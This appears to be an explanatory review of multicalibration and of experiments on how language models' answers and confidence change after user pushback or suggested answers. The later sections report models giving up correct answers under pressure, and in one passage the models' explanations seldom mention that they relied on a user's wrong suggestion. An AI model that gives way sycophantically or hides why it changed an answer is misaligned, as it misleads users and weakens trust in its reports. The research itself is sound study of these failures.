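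The collection can't include every possible group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that all the cases a predictor gets wrong could then form a group, and only a perfect predictor would pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to groups that a simple computation can pick out from the available data, such as combinations of four attributes or the branches of a small decision tree. These could include "users who objected to a medical answer" but not "answers that turned out to be wrong".

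### How the algorithm works

If the groups didn't overlap, a researcher could recalibrate each one separately. With overlapping groups, a correction for one also changes the others, so the algorithm makes small corrections until nothing is left to correct:

1. Round the confidences to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence level that contains enough answers, calculate the average residual, which is the share correct minus the confidence.
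3. If a residual is larger than the tolerance, in either direction, add it to the confidence of all the answers in that combination.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when no residual exceeds the tolerance.

The original algorithm starts with a probability of 50% for everyone. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that starts from existing confidence scores and corrects the worst combination first.

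In the evenly mixed example, all 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.8. The residual is 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1 for the 500 plain questions and 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 for the 500 answers after pushback. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm raises the first set to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.7. The Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.15, which removes the whole grouping loss. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.66, because an answer with a confidence of 0.9 is now more likely to be right than one with 0.7. A single recalibration curve couldn't have separated the two sets, because it maps every confidence of 0.8 to the same value.

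The Brier score also explains why the procedure stops. If a set of answers shares one confidence value, moving that value to the share correct lowers the overall Brier score by

(share of all answers in the set) × (residual)²

which is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 for each of the two corrections above. Suppose the algorithm has a tolerance of 0.05 and ignores sets with less than 1% of the answers. Every correction then lowers the Brier score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The score starts at 0.16 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 6,400 corrections. (Rounding can give back a little of the gain, and the published proofs allow for that.)

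Overlapping groups show why one pass may not be enough. Suppose half the questions in each condition are medical, and accuracy is five points lower on these and five points higher on the others:

| | Plain questions | After pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 85% | 65% |
| Other | 95% | 75% |

The collection contains four groups: plain, pushback, medical and other. After the corrections to 0.9 and 0.7, the first two groups look perfectly calibrated, but the medical answers at 0.9 are right only 85% of the time. That gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.02, so the algorithm moves them to 0.85. The plain answers that remain at 0.9 are now all non-medical and right 95% of the time, so they go up to 0.95. Two similar corrections follow at 0.7. All four cells of the table then have the right confidence, although none of them is a group in the collection, and the Brier score falls further, to 0.1475.

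Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration sacrifices almost no predictive accuracy, because every correction reduces squared error. By contrast, Pleiss and colleagues could sometimes equalize error rates only by discarding information.

### Limits of the guarantee

A guarantee for every answer would be even better than one for groups. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied why this is out of reach, using prediction intervals rather than confidence scores. A doctor might tell a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points, using a method whose intervals are right for 95% of patients. Standard methods can guarantee that 95% on average without assumptions about the data. But the intervals might still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough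 for everyone else.

Earlier work proved that a method which guarantees 95% coverage for each individual, whatever the data are like, must give intervals of infinite expected length. No two patients are exactly alike, so unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, we can't use data on other patients to rule out that a given patient is an exception.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Giving everyone a 99.5% interval is a crude way to achieve this. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of the population, fall within one such subgroup, they are at most 5% of it. These intervals are far too wide to be useful, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The guarantee is realistic only for a restricted class of subgroups, such as patients similar to a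 given one, and the intervals widen as the class becomes more complex. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, found a corresponding limit for yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to the question of whether an answer is correct. If no two cases are exactly alike, an interval for one individual's probability has a minimum width that no amount of data can reduce.

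These results concern guarantees made without assumptions, and a model may still do well on individual cases without such a guarantee. They mean that anyone who wants one for a language model has to decide which groups it should cover. The number of groups determines how much data the guarantee requires.

Suppose a researcher wants to check five kinds of user reply, three levels of stakes and two tones of voice. That makes 30 combinations of conditions. With ten confidence bins and 100 answers per bin, the check requires

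30 × 10 × 100 = 30,000 answers

Each of them needs a known correct answer for comparison. Even then, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.03 in a bin near 80% confidence, and halving that gap would take 120,000 answers. The count also assumes that answers spread evenly over the bins, but many models state high confidence nearly all the time. If only one answer in fifty falls into the emptiest bin, filling it takes 5,000 answers per combination, or 150,000 in total. Each additional yes-or-no feature of the conversation doubles these totals.

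Multicalibration can require fewer answers because each answer counts towards several groups. Requiring calibration only within each of the five kinds of reply, three levels of stakes and two tones gives ten groups instead of 30. If answers are spread evenly, 5,000 are enough to put at least 100 in every bin of every group. But this doesn't guarantee calibration for a particular combination, such as an angry objection when a life is at stake.

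The theoretical results are similar. The amount of data that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved sufficient grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 30 groups to 60 adds about 20%. Halving the share of answers in the smallest group multiplies the amount by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Later algorithms need less data, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound on what any method needs, and the difficult cases in its proof contain few groups. A tight tolerance can therefore require a lot of data even when the list of groups is short.

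The algorithm can also overfit. Each correction changes which answers share a confidence level, so later checks depend on the results of earlier ones on the same data. With few answers per level, the algorithm may correct differences that are due to chance.

### When ordinary methods are enough

These drawbacks raise the question of whether multicalibration is worth using. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared the results with ordinary training and with standard recalibration that ignores group membership. They mainly measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group, using a smoothed version of ECE.

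On the five tabular datasets, which covered subjects such as income and credit, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within the groups too. Multicalibration did not significantly improve simple neural networks on most of these datasets, although on one about mortgages it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. It helped more with models that were badly calibrated to begin with, but standard recalibration often did nearly as well. On medical spending data, for example, the worst group's error for a naive Bayes model was 0.287. Multicalibration reduced it to 0.104, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as raw confidence rises, reduced it to 0.122.

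The image and language datasets were different. Multicalibration reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, and in the best one, on images of tissue samples, from 0.07 to 0.02. The language results were mixed:

| Task | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Rating product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

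For toxic comments, correcting all groups with a single curve worked better than an algorithm that used group membership, so the groups' errors must have been mostly in the same direction. For product reviews, a single curve left much of the error, as happens when some groups are overconfident and others underconfident.

Ordinary training could plausibly calibrate a model within each group, because a model that minimises prediction error on data from all the groups, and can tell the groups apart, lowers its loss by removing a group's calibration error. Hansen and colleagues cite theoretical work in this direction. But their largest language model had 90 million parameters, and they trained their models directly to predict the labels on which they tested them. A chatbot's developer may never have trained it to give accurate percentages after a user objects, so the results on tabular data are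 weak evidence that it would stay calibrated in that situation. They better support the simpler first step of trying ordinary recalibration and then checking calibration within each group.

### Conversational conditions as groups

A group in multicalibration can be any set of cases identifiable from the available information, not only a group of people. For a language model, that information includes the whole conversation. Detommaso and colleagues form groups from questions and answers, and a group can also depend on how the model reasoned. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at answers about computer security to which a predictor gave a 70–80% chance of being correct. The predictor seemed well calibrated on these answers, since its mean prediction was 76% and 75% of them were correct. But when the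 model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, only 50% were correct, compared with 91% of the rest.

Treating conditions as groups also solves the problem of the changing mix. In the running example, after the algorithm's corrections to 0.9 and 0.7, the pooled ECE is zero for any share of plain questions, as long as accuracy within each condition stays the same. Two laboratories with different mixes would therefore reach the same conclusion.

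Researchers can vary conversational conditions experimentally, unlike the groups in the fairness literature. They can't change a defendant's race to see how the risk score changes, but they can ask a model the same question with and without pushback. Any systematic difference is then an effect of the pushback rather than of the kind of question that attracts it.

Conversational conditions also differ from groups of people because a risk score doesn't normally change whether a defendant reoffends, whereas pushback can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. If both conditions in the example use the same 500 questions, the model gets 100 fewer right after pushback. Lowering its confidence to 70% makes it calibrated again, but the user still gets more wrong answers than without pushback. A model that abandoned its answer at every objection and accurately reported a 50% chance of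 being right would pass any test of multicalibration. An evaluation therefore needs to compare accuracy between conditions as well as measure calibration within each one.

Users also choose the condition, often in response to the answer they have just read. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and never changes an answer. If users object to 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they object to eight of each, so the model is right in only half of the conversations with an objection. In an experiment where researchers object to every answer, it is right in 80% of them. Even if the objections are worded identically, a stated confidence of 80% is calibrated in the experiment and 30 points too high in use. A user can also reword a question until the model states a high enough confidence. The calibration guarantee is an average over all answers in a condition, so it doesn't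 cover an answer picked for its high confidence.

The list of conversational conditions is also open-ended, whereas fairness researchers usually start from a short list of attributes, such as race, sex and age, that the law or common morality singles out. Some features of a conversation deserve similar attention, for example that the user is asking about a medical emergency. Fedorova and colleagues call groups like these externally important, because predictions for them need to be reliable whether or not errors are concentrated there. Politeness, by contrast, is worth including only if tests show that it affects calibration.

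New conditions also keep appearing. Suppose users start to support their objections with documents written by another AI system. A recalibration based on older conversations is not guaranteed to hold for these cases, even if it included a group for pushback, because that group's average came from objections of a different kind. The new objections may sway the model much more.

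## Controlled experiments: doubt, contradiction and opposing advice

An objection can change a model's answer without offering any evidence. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues had models answer classification questions and then sent them short challenges such as "Are you sure?". *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) reports that the models frequently changed their answers and that accuracy often fell. FlipFlop mainly counted changed answers, so it couldn't show whether a model that lost accuracy also lost confidence. Several experiments since 2025 have also measured confidence, though not always after the challenge, when it matters most.

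### An adviser of stated reliability

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model chose an option, a second message gave it advice from a fictional adviser whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The adviser agreed with the model, disagreed or had its choice blanked out. The message also either showed the model's first answer or blanked it out. The model then answered again. It answered every question in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

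Blanking out the first answer works because a language model retains nothing between requests except the text it is given. The researchers could therefore record the model's confidence in its first choice and then remove all trace of that choice, which they could not do with a human participant, who would remember it.

Confidence here means the token probability of the chosen letter, after temperature scaling. The table gives the average signed gap between the model's final confidence in its first choice and the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. Positive values mean overconfidence. The figures come from the 2025 preprint of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published.

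| First answer | Advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Shown | None | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Hidden | Agrees | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Shown | Agrees | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Hidden | Disagrees | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Shown | Disagrees | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |
| Plain average | | 0.023 | −0.028 | −0.091 |
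| Average size, ignoring sign | | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.152 |

For Gemma 3 12B the plain average is only about +0.02, which looks like nearly perfect updating. The typical error is five times as large. It disappears from the average because the model is overconfident in some conditions and severely underconfident in another. The errors of GPT-4o cancel less well, since it is underconfident in four of the six conditions. (GPT-4o answered a harder version of the questions, with the two latitudes closer together, because it got 93% of the original ones right.)

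The overconfidence comes from seeing the first answer. With no advice, showing Gemma 3 12B its own choice raised its score from 0.001 to 0.210, although the choice contained no new information about the city. The model does more than copy the answer it sees. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and planted the wrong answer as the model's own, the model changed it about three quarters of the time, compared with 9% when it saw its real answer, so it must have processed the question again. The effect vanished when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. It then changed its answer about as often with the first answer shown (33%) as with it hidden (31%).

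Newer models also tend to stick to an answer they have given. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on short moral dilemmas. When asked again without any pushback, the models changed their verdicts far less often than their verdicts varied between fresh attempts at the same dilemma. The study recorded verdicts but not confidence, so it supports only what Kumaran and colleagues found about behaviour.

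The underconfidence comes from opposing advice. When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes if the adviser disagreed, but only 1.10 times as far if the adviser agreed. In the earlier example, disagreement from an adviser with 70% accuracy should lower a confidence of 80% to 63%. An update 2.58 times as large would lower it to 37%, enough to change the answer. Agreement should raise it to 90%, and an update 1.10 times as large would raise it to 91%. The ratios for disagreement and agreement were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma model, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

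This asymmetry doesn't fit a simple account of sycophancy, in which the model gives extra weight to whatever the other party says, because such a model would also overreact to agreement.

The points at which Gemma 3 12B switched answers show the same overreaction. Under Bayes' rule a reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, the model switched more than half the time up to much higher levels of confidence:

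| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below (Bayes' rule) | Model usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Some of the switching in the first row, where the adviser is only guessing, is ordinary variation, because the model sometimes changed a hidden answer even without advice. But when the adviser's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, the switching point rose by 15 percentage points when it should have risen by 10.

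The last of the six conditions, in which an adviser contradicts an answer the model can see, is the most realistic, because a model's first answer stays visible in an ordinary chat. Two errors work against each other in this condition, since models overreact to opposing advice but also gain confidence from seeing their own answer. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.007 because these errors happened to offset each other, although it overreacted to opposing advice more than the other two models did. A near-zero score in one condition can therefore hide opposing errors, just as an average over several conditions can. In GPT-4o the boost from seeing its own answer was too weak to offset the overreaction. It abandoned 84% of its visible answers after opposing advice, almost as many as when they were hidden (88%), and was underconfident by 0.25.

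All these scores compare the model with an ideal reasoner, not with the facts, because the fictional adviser's opinions were unrelated to the truth. The calculation also starts from the model's initial confidence, which was imperfectly calibrated. Even after temperature scaling, Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.09 on plain questions.

### Calibration after a persuasive message

Zhang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy after a challenge. Llama 3.1 8B answered a factual question in a few words and then received a message chosen at random from eight types, including "Are you certain about that?", "Most people would disagree with this" and "That is a stupid response!". Only one type proposed a different answer, and none contained evidence. The challenges continued until the model changed its answer or the conversation reached five turns.

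The ECE of the model's token probabilities, in percent, rose on all three sets of questions:

| Questions | First replies | Second replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.4 | 26.4 | 9.4 |
| SciQ (science) | 7.3 | 21.6 | 12.1 |
| NQ (search queries) | 24.1 | 35.0 | 27.5 |

The model became more overconfident each time. Every conversation has a first and a second reply, and on TriviaQA the ECEs of those two replies average 16%. The overall ECE of 9% is lower because of the later replies, cancellation, or both. The later replies aren't a fair sample of behavior under continued pressure, because a conversation continued only while the model kept its answer. They therefore come from the answers it was least likely to change.

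Zhang and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model gave to each second reply when it saw only the original question, without the conversation. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the second replies was then 8% instead of 26%. The answers, and therefore the accuracy, were the same in both calculations, so the difference must come from the conversation's effect on the probabilities rather than from lower accuracy. After the exchange, the model gave its new answers a higher probability than their accuracy justified. In about 24% of the conversations in which confidence went up, a right answer had become a wrong one, so a rise in confidence offers little reassurance.

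The size of the effect depends on the model and the confidence signal. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the token probabilities rose by 20 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5 for Gemma 2 9B. The ECE of Llama's verbalized confidence rose by about as much as that of its token probabilities, from 22% to 42%, while the ECE of P(True) rose from 23% to 32%. On the science questions, the ECE of agreement among samples improved slightly, from 33% to 30%. The results for Llama's token probabilities come from the best of five runs, so typical results may be worse. Zhang and colleagues then built a calibrator, MTCal, that corrects confidence turn by turn.

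*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured several confidence signals on the same conversations and found that their calibration moved in different directions. After one further user message, the ECE of Qwen 2.5 7B fell for verbalized confidence, rose for token probabilities and hardly changed for P(True). In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the ECE of the same model's verbalized confidence on TriviaQA rose from 44% to 58% after a challenge. The two results for verbalized confidence probably differ because the user messages did. Besides objections, Tran's messages also included requests to answer again, agreement, and correct or incorrect answers. Tran's model stated lower confidence as the conversation continued, even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved. Lowering stated confidence brings an overconfident model closer to its true accuracy, whether or not it has any reason to doubt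 a particular answer.

In Tran's study, P(True) barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed. But when the user argued for a wrong answer and the model abandoned a correct one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, which means the model switched to an answer it rated as almost certainly false. Token probabilities often rose in the same conversations, so a system that monitored only those could miss a problem that P(True) would reveal.

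*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible reason for the odd behaviour of verbalized confidence. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate request, it decided whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, the stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for a scale of verbal labels and 0.20 for a number from 0 to 100, but only 0.02 for token probabilities. The experiment did not include pushback. But if a stated percentage mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, it should fall when an objection makes the model more likely to give way, even when the answer is right.

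### Doubt and contradiction have different effects

Zhang and colleagues mixed their eight kinds of message, so their result is itself an average over conditions. Saadat and Nemzer separated two of them. They gave four models 200 problems in mathematics and reasoning, and continued each conversation in two independent ways, once with "Are you sure?" and once with "You are wrong!". The table gives the number of correct answers out of 200:

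| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with almost the same number of correct answers but were vulnerable to different messages. GPT-5.2 lost half its correct answers after the question but only 19 after the flat contradiction. Claude showed no net change after the question but lost 82 correct answers after the contradiction. If a test had used only one of these messages, the choice of message would have determined which model looked robust and which looked unreliable.

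The drops in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Claude are too large to be due to chance. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6. After "You are wrong!", Claude changed 93 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 11. Gemini 3 Pro's small gain after "Are you sure?" could be due to chance. It corrected 7 answers and changed 2 right ones to wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six if gains and losses were equally likely.

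The experiment has no condition in which the user simply asks for the answer again, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with the challenge. Huang and Zhang included such a control. Each of their tests replayed a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback, then asked for a final answer. The control left out only the pushback. On arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in some settings without any pushback. Counting every changed answer as an effect of pushback would therefore overstate that effect.

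With this control in place, Huang and Zhang found a split much like the one between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of their lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering an opinion. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini 38 percentage points more likely to change its verdict on a moral dilemma, while a mildly worded dispute added only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. The models ranked in a similar order across different wordings of an opposing opinion (average rank correlation 0.82) and across different wordings of a dispute (0.88), but the correlation between an opinion and a dispute was −0.01. A model's reaction to "I think it was wrong" is therefore almost no help in predicting its reaction to "I'm not sure that's right", at least on this material.

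Models also tend to change their answers more often when they are uncertain. Huang and Zhang first asked each model the same dilemma 21 times. An opposing opinion then changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on dilemmas where the model's answers had been divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 26 points more often than in the control over all 240 dilemmas, but 92 points more often on the ten that divided it most. Claude Opus 5 showed no measurable effect even when it was uncertain. How robust a model appears can therefore depend on the proportion of difficult questions in the test.

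Tran's experiment instead divides user messages by whether they contain an answer. Supplying the correct answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made the models drop right answers but seldom led them to correct wrong ones. Of 81 errors that Qwen 2.5 7B had already repeated once, asking again up to the fifth turn repaired two, and starting a new chat repaired none. Stating the correct answer repaired between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

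People disagree in more ways than even these distinctions capture. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) lists six targets for a challenge, such as the facts, the evidence and the model's competence, each with mild, medium and strong versions. Measuring calibration for all eighteen combinations would take thousands of questions with known answers.

### A confidence score that rewards exaggeration

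Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 100, but they did so in a third continuation of the conversation, right after the first answer. No model was asked for its confidence after "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", so the experiment can't show how well calibrated any of them was after a challenge. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 33.5% after "Are you sure?", so the model would have had to lower its average confidence by 33 points to avoid becoming more overconfident.

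The scoring of the confidence answers has a separate flaw. A model that states x gains x points if its answer is right and loses x points if it is wrong. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right. If it honestly states 70, it can expect

0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 70 = 28 points

A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 40 by stating a confidence of 100. Under this scoring rule, the best strategy is to state 100 whenever the chance of being right is above one half, and 1 whenever it is below. The Brier score rewards honest confidence instead. For the same answer, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

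Gemini 3 Pro had the highest confidence score in the experiment, 13,795 points. It got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, and a model with the same answers that always stated a confidence of 100 would have scored 13,800. Saadat and Nemzer interpret the result as good calibration, but it is equally consistent with a model that claims near-certainty every time. Constant certainty would have given GPT-5.2 a score of 6,600 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 6,200, but they scored 8,543 and 7,876. Both must have stated a confidence below 100 for at least some of their wrong answers, which the ranking doesn't show.

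Their main robustness score is also less informative than it appears. It gives one point for a correct first answer and one for a correct second answer, so after rescaling it is the average of the two accuracies. A model that changed ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones would get the same score as if it had changed nothing. The counts of changes in each direction are more useful than the score.

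### Asking for confidence can change the outcome

Asking for a percentage after each challenge, as a way to repair the design, could itself affect how the model reacts. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. The user sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer by repetition, logic, credibility or emotional appeal. After every message, the researchers asked the model the original question again, but kept this exchange out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns. They called a model robust on a question if the messages did not move it from the right answer to the wrong one.

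They then repeated the experiment and had the model give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with its answers. Average robustness fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question type, although research on people had led them to expect that the scores would strengthen resistance. Under the basic form of persuasion, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B resisted on 61% of the hate speech questions without the confidence score and on 5% with it. But Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B often became more robust. Mistral's resistance on medical questions rose from 5% to 28%.

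Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence figure may expose doubts that would otherwise have no effect, or that the extra task may interfere with answering. A comparison in which the model states an unrelated number would help distinguish these explanations. Their study measured changed answers rather than calibration, but it found that stated confidence tended to decline over several messages before the model changed its answer. This decline would be expected if stated confidence reflects readiness to stand by an answer, as Kumaran proposes.

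In experiments on pushback, asking a model to state its confidence can affect how it responds. Researchers can avoid this by asking in a separate copy of the conversation, after the model has replied. Using token probabilities also avoids the problem, but they aren't available for many commercial models.

### When giving way is rational

Changing an answer after an objection can be the right thing to do. If users object mostly to wrong answers, a model that has learned this should treat an objection as evidence that its answer is wrong. In the earlier example with selective users, it should lower its confidence from 80% to 50%.

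This reply weakens any argument based only on lost accuracy. In the experiments by Saadat and Nemzer and by Zhang and colleagues, the user challenged every answer, so the challenges carried no information about which answers were wrong, but the models could not have known this. Poor calibration after the challenge doesn't show that a model reasoned badly either, because a model can reason perfectly from what it believes about its critic and still be miscalibrated, as with the fictional adviser.

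But the defence doesn't cover everything the models did. "You are wrong!" is ordinarily stronger evidence of an error than "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the contradiction. GPT-5.2's net loss of right answers was more than three times as large after the question as after the contradiction, which would be justified only if polite doubt were the better sign of a mistake. The problems were also mathematical or logical, so a model could check its work, and a good reason to recheck a right answer doesn't justify abandoning it. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without any written calculation.

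*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that after pushback, a small Qwen model replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones. A small Llama model had similar rates, 43.1% and 14.0%. At Qwen's rates, pushback raises accuracy only if users are selective enough that fewer than about 23% of the answers they challenge were right. If half were right, as in the example of selective users, at most about 35% would be right after pushback.

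Part of that imbalance is unavoidable. An objection may rightly lower a model's confidence in its answer without pointing to a better one, since most questions have many wrong answers and only one right one. The model should then keep its answer with lower confidence or say "I don't know". An experiment that records only the final answer can't distinguish a model that kept its answer with lower confidence from one that ignored the objection, so it also has to measure confidence after the objection.

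Of the designs described here, only that of Kumaran and colleagues states how reliable the objector is, so only it can show that a model gave an objection too much weight. Gemma 3 12B gave up answers because an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed. Reasonable trust in the adviser can't justify this, because the prompt included the accuracy figure, which is no better than guessing. The model may have failed to take in the percentage, which would be a different fault. The design also doesn't link the advice to the truth.

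A real adviser would dispute the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and 800 are right, and the adviser is right 70% of the time regardless of the model's answer. With two options per question, the adviser will dispute 240 of the right answers and 140 of the wrong ones. The model is then right in 240 of the 380 disputed cases, or 63%, which matches the confidence given by Bayes' rule. Under those conditions, a model that reasons correctly is also calibrated, and a single experiment could test both its reasoning and its calibration.

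## Controlled experiments: suggested answers, flattery and friendly conversation

Users can also influence an answer before the model has given one. If someone writes "I think it's Sydney, but I'm curious what you think", a sycophantic model may adopt the suggestion. Sicilia and colleagues were the first to study how such suggestions affect a model's confidence as well as its answers.

They tested models on 3,900 difficult factual and reasoning questions and on forecasting, in which models read the beginning of a conversation, such as a negotiation over camping supplies, and predicted whether it would end in a particular way. The models answered each question with no suggested answer, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. Some of the simulated users added that they were about 20% or 80% sure. The researchers mixed the answers in different proportions to imitate users who were right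 more or less often. They measured confidence using token probabilities or the model's own rating from 1 to 10, and used Platt scaling to convert either into a probability.

Accuracy followed the users. On the forecasts, four models averaged 56% without suggestions, 20% when every suggestion was wrong and 86% when every suggestion was right. On the factual questions, three models averaged 57%, 43% and 84%. Yet the Brier score mostly improved after a suggestion, even on forecasts where all the suggestions were wrong. These are the results for forecasts, with confidence from token probabilities and users who didn't say how sure they were:

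| Suggestions that were correct | Accuracy with suggestion | Brier score without / with suggestion | Constant forecaster without / with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.24 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.28 / 0.14 | 0.27 / 0.14 |

The improvement comes mostly from the irreducible part of the Brier score, which is about 0.25 at 56% accuracy and 0.16 at 20%. A model that adopts nearly every wrong suggestion is reliably wrong, so its errors are easier to predict. Sicilia and colleagues also give this explanation, and add that the model's confidence must have remained informative, since the Brier score might otherwise have got worse. They conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

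The last column of the table casts doubt on that conclusion. It shows a calculation for an imaginary forecaster who ignores the model's confidence and gives every answer the same probability, the average accuracy over equal numbers of answers with and without suggestions. When all suggestions are wrong, that probability is 38%. This forecaster's Brier scores nearly match the real ones, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model's confidence still carried information. The forecaster also has a pooled ECE of zero, although it is underconfident by 18 points without suggestions and overconfident by 18 points after wrong ones. The real confidences were open to the same error, because the standard method fitted one curve to both conditions. (SyRoUP, the researchers' own method, lets the curve depend on the suggestion.)

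The Brier skill score corrects for such changes in predictability. On the factual questions, the improvement in Brier score grew from almost nothing when all suggestions were wrong to 0.10 when all were right, while the skill score fell from 6.5% to 2.0%. On the forecasts, the skill score stayed between −0.2% and 1.4%, so the confidences were hardly more useful than the average accuracy.

On the factual questions, users' stated confidence made little difference to the effect of their wrong suggestions. When users said they were "80% sure", wrong suggestions lowered the three models' accuracy by 18, 9 and 20 points. When they said they were "20% sure", the losses were 15, 7 and 17 points. The forecasts had two possible outcomes, so a user who is 20% sure of one should think the other more likely. Llama 3.1 8B still went along with such users, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 14% when their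 suggestions were wrong.

A reader would have had trouble noticing this from the models' explanations. Sicilia and colleagues examined a sample of explanations by Qwen2 72B, half of them written after a wrong suggestion, and only 1.5% of the sample mentioned relying on what the user had said.

### How the user words the suggestion

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, varied the wording much more widely. They gave 14 open models about 42,600 factual questions, posing each one alone, with a correct suggestion, and with a wrong one. They worded the suggestions in 21 ways that differed along eight dimensions, including the user's expertise, confidence and source, social pressure, and the stakes.

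The most harmful version was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. The next most harmful version attributed the answer to an expert in the area and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Users who said they were "not very sure" had the least influence, whether they were right or wrong. That fits the small effect of stated percentages in the earlier experiment, although the models Seo and colleagues tested responded more clearly to hedging in words.

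Claims about the user's expertise mattered little. Average accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between users who called themselves experts, experts in another field or non-experts. It also differed by at most two points between levels of social pressure, and by at most four between levels of implied stakes. These figures only compare versions of a suggestion with each other. A wrong suggestion did harm in every version, so a user could mislead the model without claiming any expertise.

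All of these results are about the models' answers. Averaged over topics, the models abandoned 20% of their right answers after a wrong suggestion and corrected 53% of their wrong answers after a right one. They also changed 4.5% of their right answers to wrong ones after the user suggested the right answer, so some changes probably come from the altered prompt rather than from a tendency to agree with the user.

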